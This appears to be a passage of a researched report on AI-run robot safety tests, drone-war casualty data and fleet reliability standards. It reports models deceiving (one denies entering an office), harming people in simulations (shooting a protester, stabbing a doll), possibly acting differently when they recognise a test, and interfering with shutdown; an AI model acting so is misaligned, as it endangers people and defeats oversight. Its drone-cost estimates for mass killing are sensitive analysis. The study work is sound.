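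*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model steering a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulation. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The much more capable Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The experiment was designed to bring out failures, so these rates don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use, but the results are strong evidence that written tests overestimate how safely a model will run a robot.

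*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes another simulation, in which each model controlled a robot that carried a gun but had only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the way. In 20 of 30 runs, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. The other three models never shot anyone.

These results partly contradict the claim that a million copies make the same mistake a million times. Copies of GPT-5.6 facing that protester would split roughly 70 to 30. But the choice of model mattered more than chance, and a company makes that choice once for its whole fleet. A record of no shootings in 30 runs of a scene is also less reassuring for a large fleet than for one robot, because it is consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

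Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, on 36 simulated tasks with a robot arm. In about half of the tasks, the request was harmless but the scene made it dangerous. For example, one request was to wipe a power strip with a cloth, and the cloth was visibly wet. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, and between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its settings. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the highest unsafe rate at its highest reasoning effort and the lowest at low effort, possibly because it left more tasks unfinished at low effort. Unsafe outcomes included offensive drawings and changed settings as well as physical danger, so the percentages are not injury rates.

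### Real robot arms

The largest of the tests on physical machines is RoboHarm, which the research group Robocurve published in September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how three AI models each controlled a pair of robot arms and received each of five hazardous instructions 20 times, for a total of 300 trials. The instructions included stabbing a baby doll and putting a power bank in a pot of water.

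| Model | Refused as unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The third model, a VLA, completed few tasks because it was clumsy, and it cannot refuse in words. A model with a low completion rate can therefore lack caution entirely, which will matter more as robots become more skilful.

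In *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of the 100 dangerous tasks that researchers told it to carry out. The paper reports that leading models "prefer" to carry out such tasks up to 97% of the time, but the figure measures how often the model obeyed. The surviving records also do not show whether every appliance had power or what every container held.

Fable 5.1's refusals are the best available evidence that copies of a model make the same errors. It refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials and attempted the other four tasks in all 80. If it had refused at random, with a 20% chance each time, the odds against this pattern would be about 10²¹ to one. In a fleet running this model, nearly all the robots would probably refuse the first instruction and obey the other four. As a measure of the model's caution, the 100 trials are therefore closer to five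 observations than to 100. Each instruction had only one wording, and a different wording might have changed all 20 results for that instruction.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of situations, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. Some instructions were harmful, and others were safe only if the robot took a sensible route, noticed a cat jumping into a basket, or remembered an allergy that the user had mentioned earlier. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, counted as harm.

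| Model, without added safeguards | Harm in simulation | Harm on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | not tested |

Each model attempted each task on the real arm only once, so 2 harmful runs out of 13 are consistent with a true rate between 2% and 45%. GPT-6 Luna is missing from the last column because it moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers feared it would damage the equipment or injure them. Some of the harm Grok 4.7 caused also came from unsteady movement, including hitting the table and a camera, which better moral judgment would not have prevented.

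Researchers have also bypassed the safeguards of AI-run robots already on sale, as *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* acknowledges.

### From test results to harm per hour

GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of the harmful tasks in RoboHarm, reached an unsafe outcome in 72–94% of Sun and Zhang's, and did harm in 11% of Zhu and colleagues' simulated runs. The model is the same, but the mix of tasks and the definitions of harm are not. No one percentage says how dangerous it is, and none can go straight into the harm relation, which needs a rate per hour:

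harm per machine per hour = dangerous situations per hour × share handled wrongly × share of those errors that injure someone

The tests estimate only the middle factor, the share of dangerous situations that a robot handles wrongly. Suppose that a delivery robot meets one dangerous situation every 1,000 hours, and that one error in 20 injures someone. The 20,000 robots in the invented city would then injure someone about every nine hours if they handled 11% of these situations wrongly, and almost every hour if they handled 94% wrongly. Nobody has published how often general-purpose robots meet dangerous situations, and the rate assumed here could easily be wrong by more than the factor of 8.5 between the two test results.

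Robots can also cause harm through ordinary clumsiness. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that moves as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. The city's fleet would make two million a day. Most would be harmless, and most would be unrelated to one another, so they would cause regular accidents rather than a sudden catastrophe.

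### Staged scenes and test recognition

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and a robot arm on a bare table with a knife, a loaf and a doll gives them good reason to. A model might act more safely than usual because it expects to be graded, or it might stab the doll because nobody can get hurt.

Zhu and colleagues found one such difference, though they do not attribute it to the models recognising a test. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On the real arm, those two models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, never safely completed either of two tasks that required moving a blade near a person's hand, and in many trials they did not start. Simulations may overstate the danger of some models around people. Two tasks are only weak evidence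 of this, but they do show that good or bad behaviour in a simulator may not carry over to a real room.

The main concern in *The case for physical AI safety* is robot models that do very well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in use. Buyers would reject a robot that often failed visibly, which would tend to keep its fleet small. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could be running on millions of robots before its failures appeared. Testing more copies would not reveal the problem, because every copy would recognise the same tests.

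The test scenes also leave out much of what happens around a working robot. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), existing benchmarks don't introduce faults at set times, and no test measures how long a full safety response takes on a real robot. Zhu and colleagues' simulated runs took about four minutes each, mostly for simple tabletop tasks.

### What a fleet test would need

In all these experiments, one model controlled one robot or one pair of arms. Google's planner can already coordinate different kinds of robots, so wrong information about a room could pass from one robot to another. A test of a fleet would have to include the messages between robots, as well as the dispatcher and remote staff they share.

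Such a test would also need varied scenes more than repeated ones. If a model goes through 3,000 varied scenes without a dangerous error, the true rate in scenes of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. At the speed and price of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, running those scenes would take about eight and a half days on one simulator and cost roughly $2,400. To measure how correlated the robots' errors are, the testers would then give hundreds of simulated robots in different surroundings the same trigger, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty map, and count how many erred together. They would also repeat a sample of the scenes with real robots and dummies to check how far the simulator can be trusted.

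The same test could measure how long the fleet takes to stop. Testers would order a halt with some radio links down, then record the average stopping time and how long the last robot took. The halt should prevent the robots from finishing a task, because some language models in software-only experiments have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Testers could mix the trials into recordings of ordinary working days to make it harder for the AI system to recognize that it is being tested.

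A software update can change how every robot behaves, so the results would apply only to the version tested. A company that updated its robots weekly would have to run several simulators at once to finish the 3,000 scenes before the next update.

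## Drone warfare and published estimates of mass harm

Researchers staged every danger in the robot tests and used dolls instead of people. Armies in Ukraine use small drones on a huge scale to kill and injure people, so the war is the best available evidence of how much harm each machine does when its users intend harm. Several writers have estimated how many people drones could kill in the worst case. Their totals depend heavily on how many drones it takes to kill one person, and records from the war can help check that number.

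### Drone production and military casualties

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025 was 16 million. Most of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers using the picture from an onboard camera. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна, 2026) gives an estimate of 8–9 million of these for 2026. It adds that Russian assault groups used to have 30 to 50 soldiers, and that the number of FPV drones has changed how Russia attacks.

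*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) cites a ministry statement that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries rather than production.

The ministry also says that Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*; ArmyInform, 2026, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*). ArmyInform is the military's own news agency. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on soldiers (*Army of Drones bonus program delivers results*).

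The ministry's figures are one side's claims about its enemy and are hard to check. McCabe (2026), in *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Russia has had 1.4 million casualties from all causes since the invasion of 2022, including 450,000 deaths. That averages about 27,000 casualties a month, while the ministry claims about 30,000 a month from drones alone. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, estimates that drones cause 80% of all casualties in the war. If he and the ministry are both right, Russia has had about 38,000 casualties a month in 2026, some 40% more than its average for the war. Casualties may have risen that much, but it is safer to treat the ministry's figure as an upper estimate.

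### Civilian casualties

UN monitors publish only the civilian casualties they have verified, so their totals are probably too low. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, has a slightly higher revised count and describes these as casualties in frontline areas. Such drones had killed 395 civilians in the more than three years up to April 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*.

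Short-range drones caused almost 30% of civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025, more than any other weapon, according to UN News' *Short-range drones* (2025). Their share had fallen to 19% by October 2026, although they hurt more people than before, killing 68 and injuring 380 that month. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55% of October's casualties, as the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) shows. All weapons together killed 2,957 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, as mission head Danielle Bell noted in *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

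Small drones are very numerous, but their range is short, so most of the harm they have done to civilians has been near the front line. In distant cities, most of the harm came from far fewer, larger weapons. The deadliest single attack of 2025 hit the western Ukrainian city of Ternopil with long-range weapons and killed at least 38 people.

Casualty counts also don't include all of the harm. Bell said short-range drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable". Essential services shut down, and in some places it became too dangerous to treat or evacuate people.

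### Harm per drone

At Zelensky's rate, Ukraine would produce about 8.3 million drones in ten months, or 28 for each Russian soldier it claims its drones killed or wounded. If about a third of those soldiers died, as in the CSIS totals, Ukraine made 86 drones for each death. If only 15% died, as among civilians hit by short-range drones in 2025, it made about 185 for each death.

These averages include drones that only observe and drones that are still in storage. Of the strikes that Ukraine confirmed in 2025, only 29% hit soldiers, while the rest hit vehicles, drones and other targets. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If that share applied to all drones, there would be one casualty for every seven that arrived.

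The same figures give a rough hourly rate. A small attack drone flies for about 15 minutes and usually makes only one attack, so 28 of them fly for at most seven hours in total. They therefore cause at least one casualty per seven hours of flight, about 70 times the rate of the faulty delivery robots in the invented city, which injured one person per 500 hours. Delivery robots carry no weapons and would probably do less harm than military drones even if someone deliberately used them to hurt people. Still, one injury per 500 hours is not an upper limit for machines built or adapted to cause harm.

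A one-way drone destroys itself when it attacks, so a fleet can make no more attacks than it has drones. A humanoid robot can keep hurting people until someone stops it or it breaks down, so estimates based on one-way drones don't set an upper limit on the harm that robots in general could do.

### Pilots and autonomy

Nearly all of this evidence concerns machines under human control. Choussat writes that people still pilot most small attack drones, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, and that an AI system takes over only for the last part of an attack. Nobody has published a count of fully autonomous strikes. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, write that some drones used in Ukraine could in principle work alone, but that it is hard to establish whether any did. They also cite a 2021 UN report that an autonomous drone may have attacked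 retreating fighters in Libya.

The war therefore shows how much harm people can do with millions of machines, but not how an AI system would choose its victims. It also shows that the number of pilots limits how many drones can be used at once, because each drone needs a person's attention.

During a local ceasefire in October 2026, UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, but mines continued to hurt people. Users can stop flying piloted drones when a ceasefire begins, but they can't order a mine to stop. An autonomous drone that nobody could recall would be more like a mine.

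### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Debate about drones as a means of mass killing grew after the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and showed tiny drones that recognise and kill chosen people. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind it, said that such weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views, according to Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

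The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied in "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". Max Tegmark, Russell and colleagues then wrote a detailed rebuttal. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), they argued that countries may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence against drones is hard, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack.

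Later events support their view that countries would build drones in large numbers, since Ukraine alone now makes 10 million a year. But Ukraine makes them to fight an army, and no state has openly built a drone force for the mass killing of civilians. The failure rate of 75% and the casualty figures together show that countermeasures work, but not well enough. Among terrorist groups, Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul, according to Kallenborn. That is far from a coordinated attack by thousands of drones. Maas and colleagues think that any such group is unlikely to be able to reach a global scale and would find it hard to prepare a very large attack unnoticed.

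### One drone per person

Turchin estimated the cost of killing everyone on Earth with drones. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that each drone would kill one person, that every drone would reach its target and that nobody would defend themselves. At $30 each, then the price of a cheap camera drone, the total was $300 billion. He considered this too much even for a superpower and suggested that one would pay at most $100 billion, or $10 per drone.

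He expected prices to fall that far. A standard cost calculator gave a sevenfold reduction if production rose a thousandfold, so from a bulk price of under $10 he arrived at about $1.30 per drone. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so costs would halve with every 3.6 doublings of production, close to the three that Forethought gives for the economy as a whole.

So far the forecast has been too high for the number of drones and too low for their price. Turchin cited a prediction that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put sales in 2020 at about 5 million. The small attack drones used in today's wars cost about $500 each, according to Choussat. At that price, one for each of 10 billion people would cost $5 trillion. Ukraine would need 1,000 years to make that many at its present rate. Making them would still take 20 years at 500 million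 a year, the top of Epoch's ambitious range for 2030.

The assumption of one death per drone makes an even larger difference. At the war's ratio of 86 drones per death, killing 10 billion people would take 860 billion drones and cost $430 trillion, about four years of the world's economic output.

Turchin names four conditions under which drones could become a global catastrophic risk:

- Artificial general intelligence arrives well after cheap manufacturing and the simpler AI that drones need.
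- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $10 each and perhaps less than $1.
- Defences fall behind.
- The world's military powers come to treat drone swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians.

The condition about general intelligence differs from the others because the early arrival of general intelligence would not make drones safe. Turchin includes it because a superintelligent system would be a bigger danger than drones and could take over any that existed. The price condition is far from being met. Defences are behind drones in some places and ahead in others. The last condition depends on political choices, which a war between great powers could change within months.

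He concludes that drones alone are unlikely to cause human extinction, since submarine crews and people on very remote islands, for instance, might survive. He puts the chance at about 1% but gives no calculation. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

### Cost, supply and incentives

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute estimates that killing 100,000 people with small autonomous drones might one day cost $40 million, or $400 per death. He assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the cost. By his estimate, a nuclear attack costs about as much per death, but nuclear weapons are far more expensive to develop.

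Maas and colleagues compare this with published prices for nuclear weapons, including estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. They conclude that drones would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The war record suggests a wider gap, because at its rate of 86 drones per death and a price of $500 per drone, 100,000 deaths would cost $4.3 billion, more than 100 times Aguirre's figure.

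Neither ratio applies directly to civilians. Soldiers at the front spread out, dig in and carry equipment against drones, while most city dwellers have no such protection. But Aguirre assumes a success rate for a machine that nobody has used on a large scale. The table shows how much the choice of ratio matters for reaching one million deaths, the lowest toll that Maas and colleagues call a global catastrophe.

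| Basis | Drones per death | Drones for 1 million deaths | Years of Ukraine's present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's simple model | 1 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| Aguirre's assumptions | 2 | 2 million | 0.2 |
| War record, if a third of casualties die | 86 | 86 million | 8.6 |
| War record, if 15% of casualties die | 185 | 185 million | 18.5 |

For a bounding estimate, an analyst would have to use the top row unless there was a good reason to rely on defences.

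Maas and colleagues think drone swarms are unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, partly because of limited supply. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years. Ukraine now makes more than 100 times that total a year. They acknowledged that motivated states might greatly increase production, and this increase has weakened their case considerably. If factories can make 100–200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, as Epoch estimates, one or two years of world output would include enough drones to kill a million people, even at the Ukraine war's ratios of drones to deaths.

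The other reasons Maas and colleagues give have held up better. An attacker would still have to bring the drones within reach of the victims, which the cost comparison does not cover. Most states that want to threaten mass destruction already have more powerful ways to do it, so drones would probably add to those arsenals rather than replace them. For this reason, they consider the use of AI in nuclear command a greater danger than drone swarms.

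The argument from incentives is weakest when a government attacks its own population. A nuclear weapon is useless for that purpose because it would destroy the country the rulers want to keep. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. Aguirre also points out that autonomous drones would leave buildings and land largely undamaged, making them more useful for taking territory.

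### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn examines whether drone swarms belong in the same class as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to a review he cites, the US government alone has used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". Some only list types of weapon, so they can't be used to decide whether a new type qualifies. Others are based on the number of deaths, which is too broad because it includes chemical plants that terrorists might attack. He therefore compares drone swarms with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they cause injury.

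Kallenborn argues that the harm grows with the number of drones, so a large enough swarm can pass any casualty threshold, whether 1,000 or 100,000. He considers the main limit on swarm size to be the software needed to coordinate so many machines. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, he shows how quickly that limit is rising by noting that the chip maker Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

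Drone light shows demonstrate that one operator can launch thousands of drones, but not that thousands of drones can coordinate an attack. By Kallenborn's definition, drones form a swarm only if they exchange information and adjust to one another. Drones that follow a plan made in advance are "drones en masse". The light-show drones that fell in Melbourne followed such a plan, and those in Intel's displays probably did too. The piloted drones in Ukraine are not a swarm by his definition either.

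A more basic objection is that rifles and artillery shells can also pass any threshold if there are enough of them. Aguirre responds that an army with conventional weapons needs roughly twice as many people to kill twice as many, while one person with little support could direct any number of autonomous drones. On this view, Ukraine's drones are conventional weapons because each attack needs a pilot, but similar drones without pilots might not be.

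Kallenborn applies the label "weapon of mass destruction" only to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous, because he thinks they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and then a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle. Aguirre, by contrast, thinks drones are much more selective than other weapons of mass destruction, and that leaders might therefore be readier to use them. If AI gets better at recognising people and objects, that will weaken Kallenborn's reason for the label and strengthen Aguirre's.

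Drones do not injure people in a new way, as disease, poison and radiation do. Kallenborn also judges them less deadly than traditional weapons of mass destruction and a poor strategic deterrent, because an enemy has many possible defences. Classifying armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have a modest practical effect at first. Two treaties that forbid such weapons on the seabed and in space would cover the swarms, but neither restricts their use on land.

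When Kallenborn wrote, there was hardly any evidence from real attacks. The closest case was a rebel attack on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Kallenborn gives the number of drones as 13 in his study and ten in his article, while Turchin gives 31. Russia reported no injuries, while the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher worth $400 million. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

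### Whether existing technology is enough

Choussat argues that mass killing by autonomous drones needs no further breakthrough, because the necessary components already exist or nearly do, and the remaining work is to combine them cheaply. In his view, drones at the front still need pilots mainly because soldiers hide, use decoys and fight close to their own side. An attacker who did not care who died could do without a pilot's judgement, so the shortage of autonomous drones on the battlefield is poor evidence that an indiscriminate attack is far off.

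This is a sound warning against reading too much into the war record, but it does not prove that such a weapon would work. As with NASA's lunar factory, the whole system could fail even if there is a plausible way to perform each function. Choussat describes no test of a complete system, and he leaves open whether huge numbers of cheap killer drones will be widely available in five, ten or 15 years.

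He agrees with Maas and colleagues that most countries have little reason to build such weapons, since armies want to hit particular targets. He expects them to appeal more to isolated governments that lack nuclear weapons and want to deter stronger enemies. Kallenborn's doubts about deterrence apply here too, because a threat is less convincing if nobody knows what share of the drones would get through.

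The two also differ on defence. Kallenborn suggests that countries could hang nets everywhere if small drones became common, and Ukraine has already covered miles of road with them. Choussat replies that such protection works locally but would have to be in place across a whole city before an attack. Defences are growing. Ukraine's drones hit 32,000 Russian drones in 2025, and Powers mentions interceptor drones that cost less than $2,000. Such an interceptor is much cheaper than a long-range drone worth tens of thousands of dollars, but can cost up to four times as much as a $500 drone. Defenders can therefore afford to shoot down large drones one by one, but they need cheaper protection against small ones.

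Choussat expects that more people would die in the weeks after an attack on a city than in the attack itself, because survivors could not safely fetch food or reach a doctor. He gives no figures, but Bell's description of the Ukrainian front makes this credible. Deaths could therefore exceed Turchin's figure of one per drone, even if each drone can attack only once.

### From a battlefield to a continent

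The war also gives a rough estimate of how many drones it would take to threaten a continent. As round guesses, suppose that Ukraine uses 10 million drones a year over a belt of 25,000 square kilometres containing 750,000 Russian soldiers. Europe has about 400 times that area and 1,000 times as many people. Matching the number of drones per square kilometre would take 4 billion a year, and matching the number per person would take 10 billion. These are respectively eight and 20 times the highest output that Epoch considers possible for the end of 2030.

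As with coverage by robots, fewer drones would be needed because people live close together. If 90% of Europeans lived on a tenth of the land, matching the front's drone density there would take 400 million drones a year, which is within Epoch's ambitious range. That would be about one drone a year for every two people, compared with 13 for every soldier in the belt.

Attacking a whole continent would take more than factory output. Drones at the front have pilots, repair crews and supply roads a short distance behind them, and have been adapted over years to fight one enemy. An attacker would need the same support in every region of the continent, or drones that could operate without it. Production on that scale would also be hard to hide, and other countries would have years to build defences or more drones of their own.

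These obstacles are much smaller for a single city. Covering 1,000 square kilometres at the density of the front would take 400,000 drones a year, or about two weeks of Ukraine's output. Maas and colleagues accept that drones could one day cause mass casualties in cities, but doubt that they could cause a global catastrophe.

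## Reliability targets for one robot and for a fleet

Civilian robots have safety functions, such as a sensor that stops the machine when somebody comes too close. Engineers set targets for how rarely these functions may fail, but the targets apply to single machines and installations. A failure rate that is low enough for one robot can mean several failures an hour among ten million robots. The rate is also little help in estimating the risk from faults that all the robots share.

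### What the standards cover

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" because much of the danger depends on the tool it holds and where it works. The second part covers the finished installation.

A robot that has to move slowly for safety may not exceed 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm. At that speed a 60-kilogram machine has about 2 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 68 joules at a brisk walking pace. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also includes some cybersecurity requirements and the rules for robots that work alongside people, which ISO used to publish separately as ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report). ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure on each part of the body. For example, a robot may press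 on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

These rules fit humanoids badly. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and that the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, does not apply in factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. If a 60-kilogram humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, 250 times its kinetic energy at the reduced speed.

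ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in mid-2026. In September it had no publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), and the new edition of ISO 13482 was awaiting final approval. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will have to show that walking robots are safe before any European standard fully describes how. ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, but much of the recent growth in humanoid sales has come from parks and shops.

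China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Most of the figures the article reports concern ability, such as the requirement that a robot succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object. That rate may be good enough for sorting parcels, but it would be far too low for a protective stop.

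The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, mentions fleets. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes a fleet as a system of such robots and says the user's duties concern "the specific operating environment", so the standard covers the robots in one warehouse. None of these standards sets a target for all the robots in the world that run the same software. Research has also concentrated on single machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

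### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, assigns each safety function a performance level from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). According to the switch maker IDEC, the level depends mainly on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508, a more general standard, uses similar bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). Under ISO 10218, the default performance level is d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects a person, and c for the emergency stop.

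The table shows how often one safety function would fail dangerously if the robots ran continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One robot | 20,000 robots | 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Every 1–11 years | Every 30 minutes to 5 hours | 100–1,000 an hour |
| b | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Every 11–38 years | Every 5–17 hours | 30–100 an hour |
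| c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 330,000 | Every 38–114 years | Every 17–50 hours | 10–30 an hour |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Every 114–1,140 years | Every 2–21 days | 1–10 an hour |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Every 1,140–11,400 years | Every 21–208 days | One every 1–10 hours |

Level d is reasonable for a single machine, because a robot that runs for five years has less than a 5% chance of losing its protective stop. But ten million such robots would have between one and ten of these failures every hour. To keep the population to one failure a day, each robot's rate would have to be about 4 in a billion per hour. That is better than level e requires and falls within SIL 4, the strictest level of IEC 61508.

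These numbers cover only one safety function. A robot with four separate functions at level d could have four times as many dangerous failures.

### Why a dangerous failure is not yet an injury

A dangerous failure means only that a safety function no longer works correctly, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. A robot whose person sensor has failed this way may work normally all day. It hurts someone only if they step into its path before anyone discovers the fault, and it hits them hard enough to cause injury.

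As an example with invented figures, suppose each robot checks its sensor once a day, a person steps into its path once every 100 hours of operation, and one in ten collisions causes a serious injury. About 11% of failures would then lead to a collision before the next check, and 1.1% to a serious injury. At level d, ten million robots would seriously injure roughly 100 to 1,000 people a year. If they checked their sensors only once a year, nearly every failure would lead to a collision, causing about nine times as many injuries.

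By comparison, ten million cars with Waymo's record would have about 5,900 crashes a year involving a serious injury or death. Independent sensor failures at level d might therefore add fairly little to the ordinary accidents of a large robot population.

The failure rate also largely leaves out systematic faults, such as programming errors, which every copy of the software shares. It mainly describes parts that wear out or break at random. One contributor to an engineers' forum run by the chip maker Analog Devices says the contribution of systematic faults is "generally considered unquantifiable". Standards address these faults mostly by prescribing how engineers should design, review and test the software.

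An AI model's bad judgement is even harder to account for in a reliability target. In Sun and Zhang's simulation, a robot arm wiped a power strip with a wet cloth, which could happen without any safety function failing. The arm carried out the planned movement, and a protective stop rated at performance level e would not have prevented it.

### The beta factor

Engineers often build a safety function from two channels, such as two sensors with separate wiring, either of which can stop the robot. If the channels fail independently, both are rarely out of order together. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that have a cause in common with the other channel, such as damp, a wrong calibration or a design error. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ and technicians check both every T hours, the pair fails at a rate of about

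((1 − β) × λ)² × T + β × λ

If λ is 1 in 100,000 per hour and checks are 1,000 hours apart, a pair with no shared causes of failure fails about once in 10 million hours. With a β of 5% the rate is six times as high, and with 15% it is 16 times as high, which lowers the function from level d to level c. More frequent checks reduce only the rate of failures without a shared cause.

So it matters a great deal whether β is 5% or 15%, and engineers have often assumed values that were too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. Earlier calculations had used a β of 5–7% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, but the records suggested 11–20%. Of the 795 dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real emergency, 211 had a shared cause. Results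 varied widely between installations, and some had no shared-cause failures for certain kinds of equipment.

IEC 61508 gives a β-factor range of 0.5–5% for programmable electronics and 1–10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. Engineers get a figure by scoring their design against a checklist. In *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) considers this method often too pessimistic, whereas Hauge and colleagues found it too optimistic for oil and gas. She adds that the checklist reflects the technology of its time and concentrates on design, although most common-cause failures in railway records came from how people operated the equipment. For a worst-case estimate, counts of actual failures should take priority over a checklist. The railway finding probably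 applies to robots too, because operating them involves updates, remote staff and maintenance routines.

### From two channels to ten million robots

Applying the beta factor to a fleet goes beyond its use in these standards. IEC 61508 limits the term "common cause failure" to separate channels of one system, in the definition that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, reproduce. Redundant channels back each other up, so a single failure does no harm. Ten million robots in ten million places do not protect one another, and each one that fails adds to the harm. A fleet estimate therefore goes back to the harm relation and adds how often the event happens:

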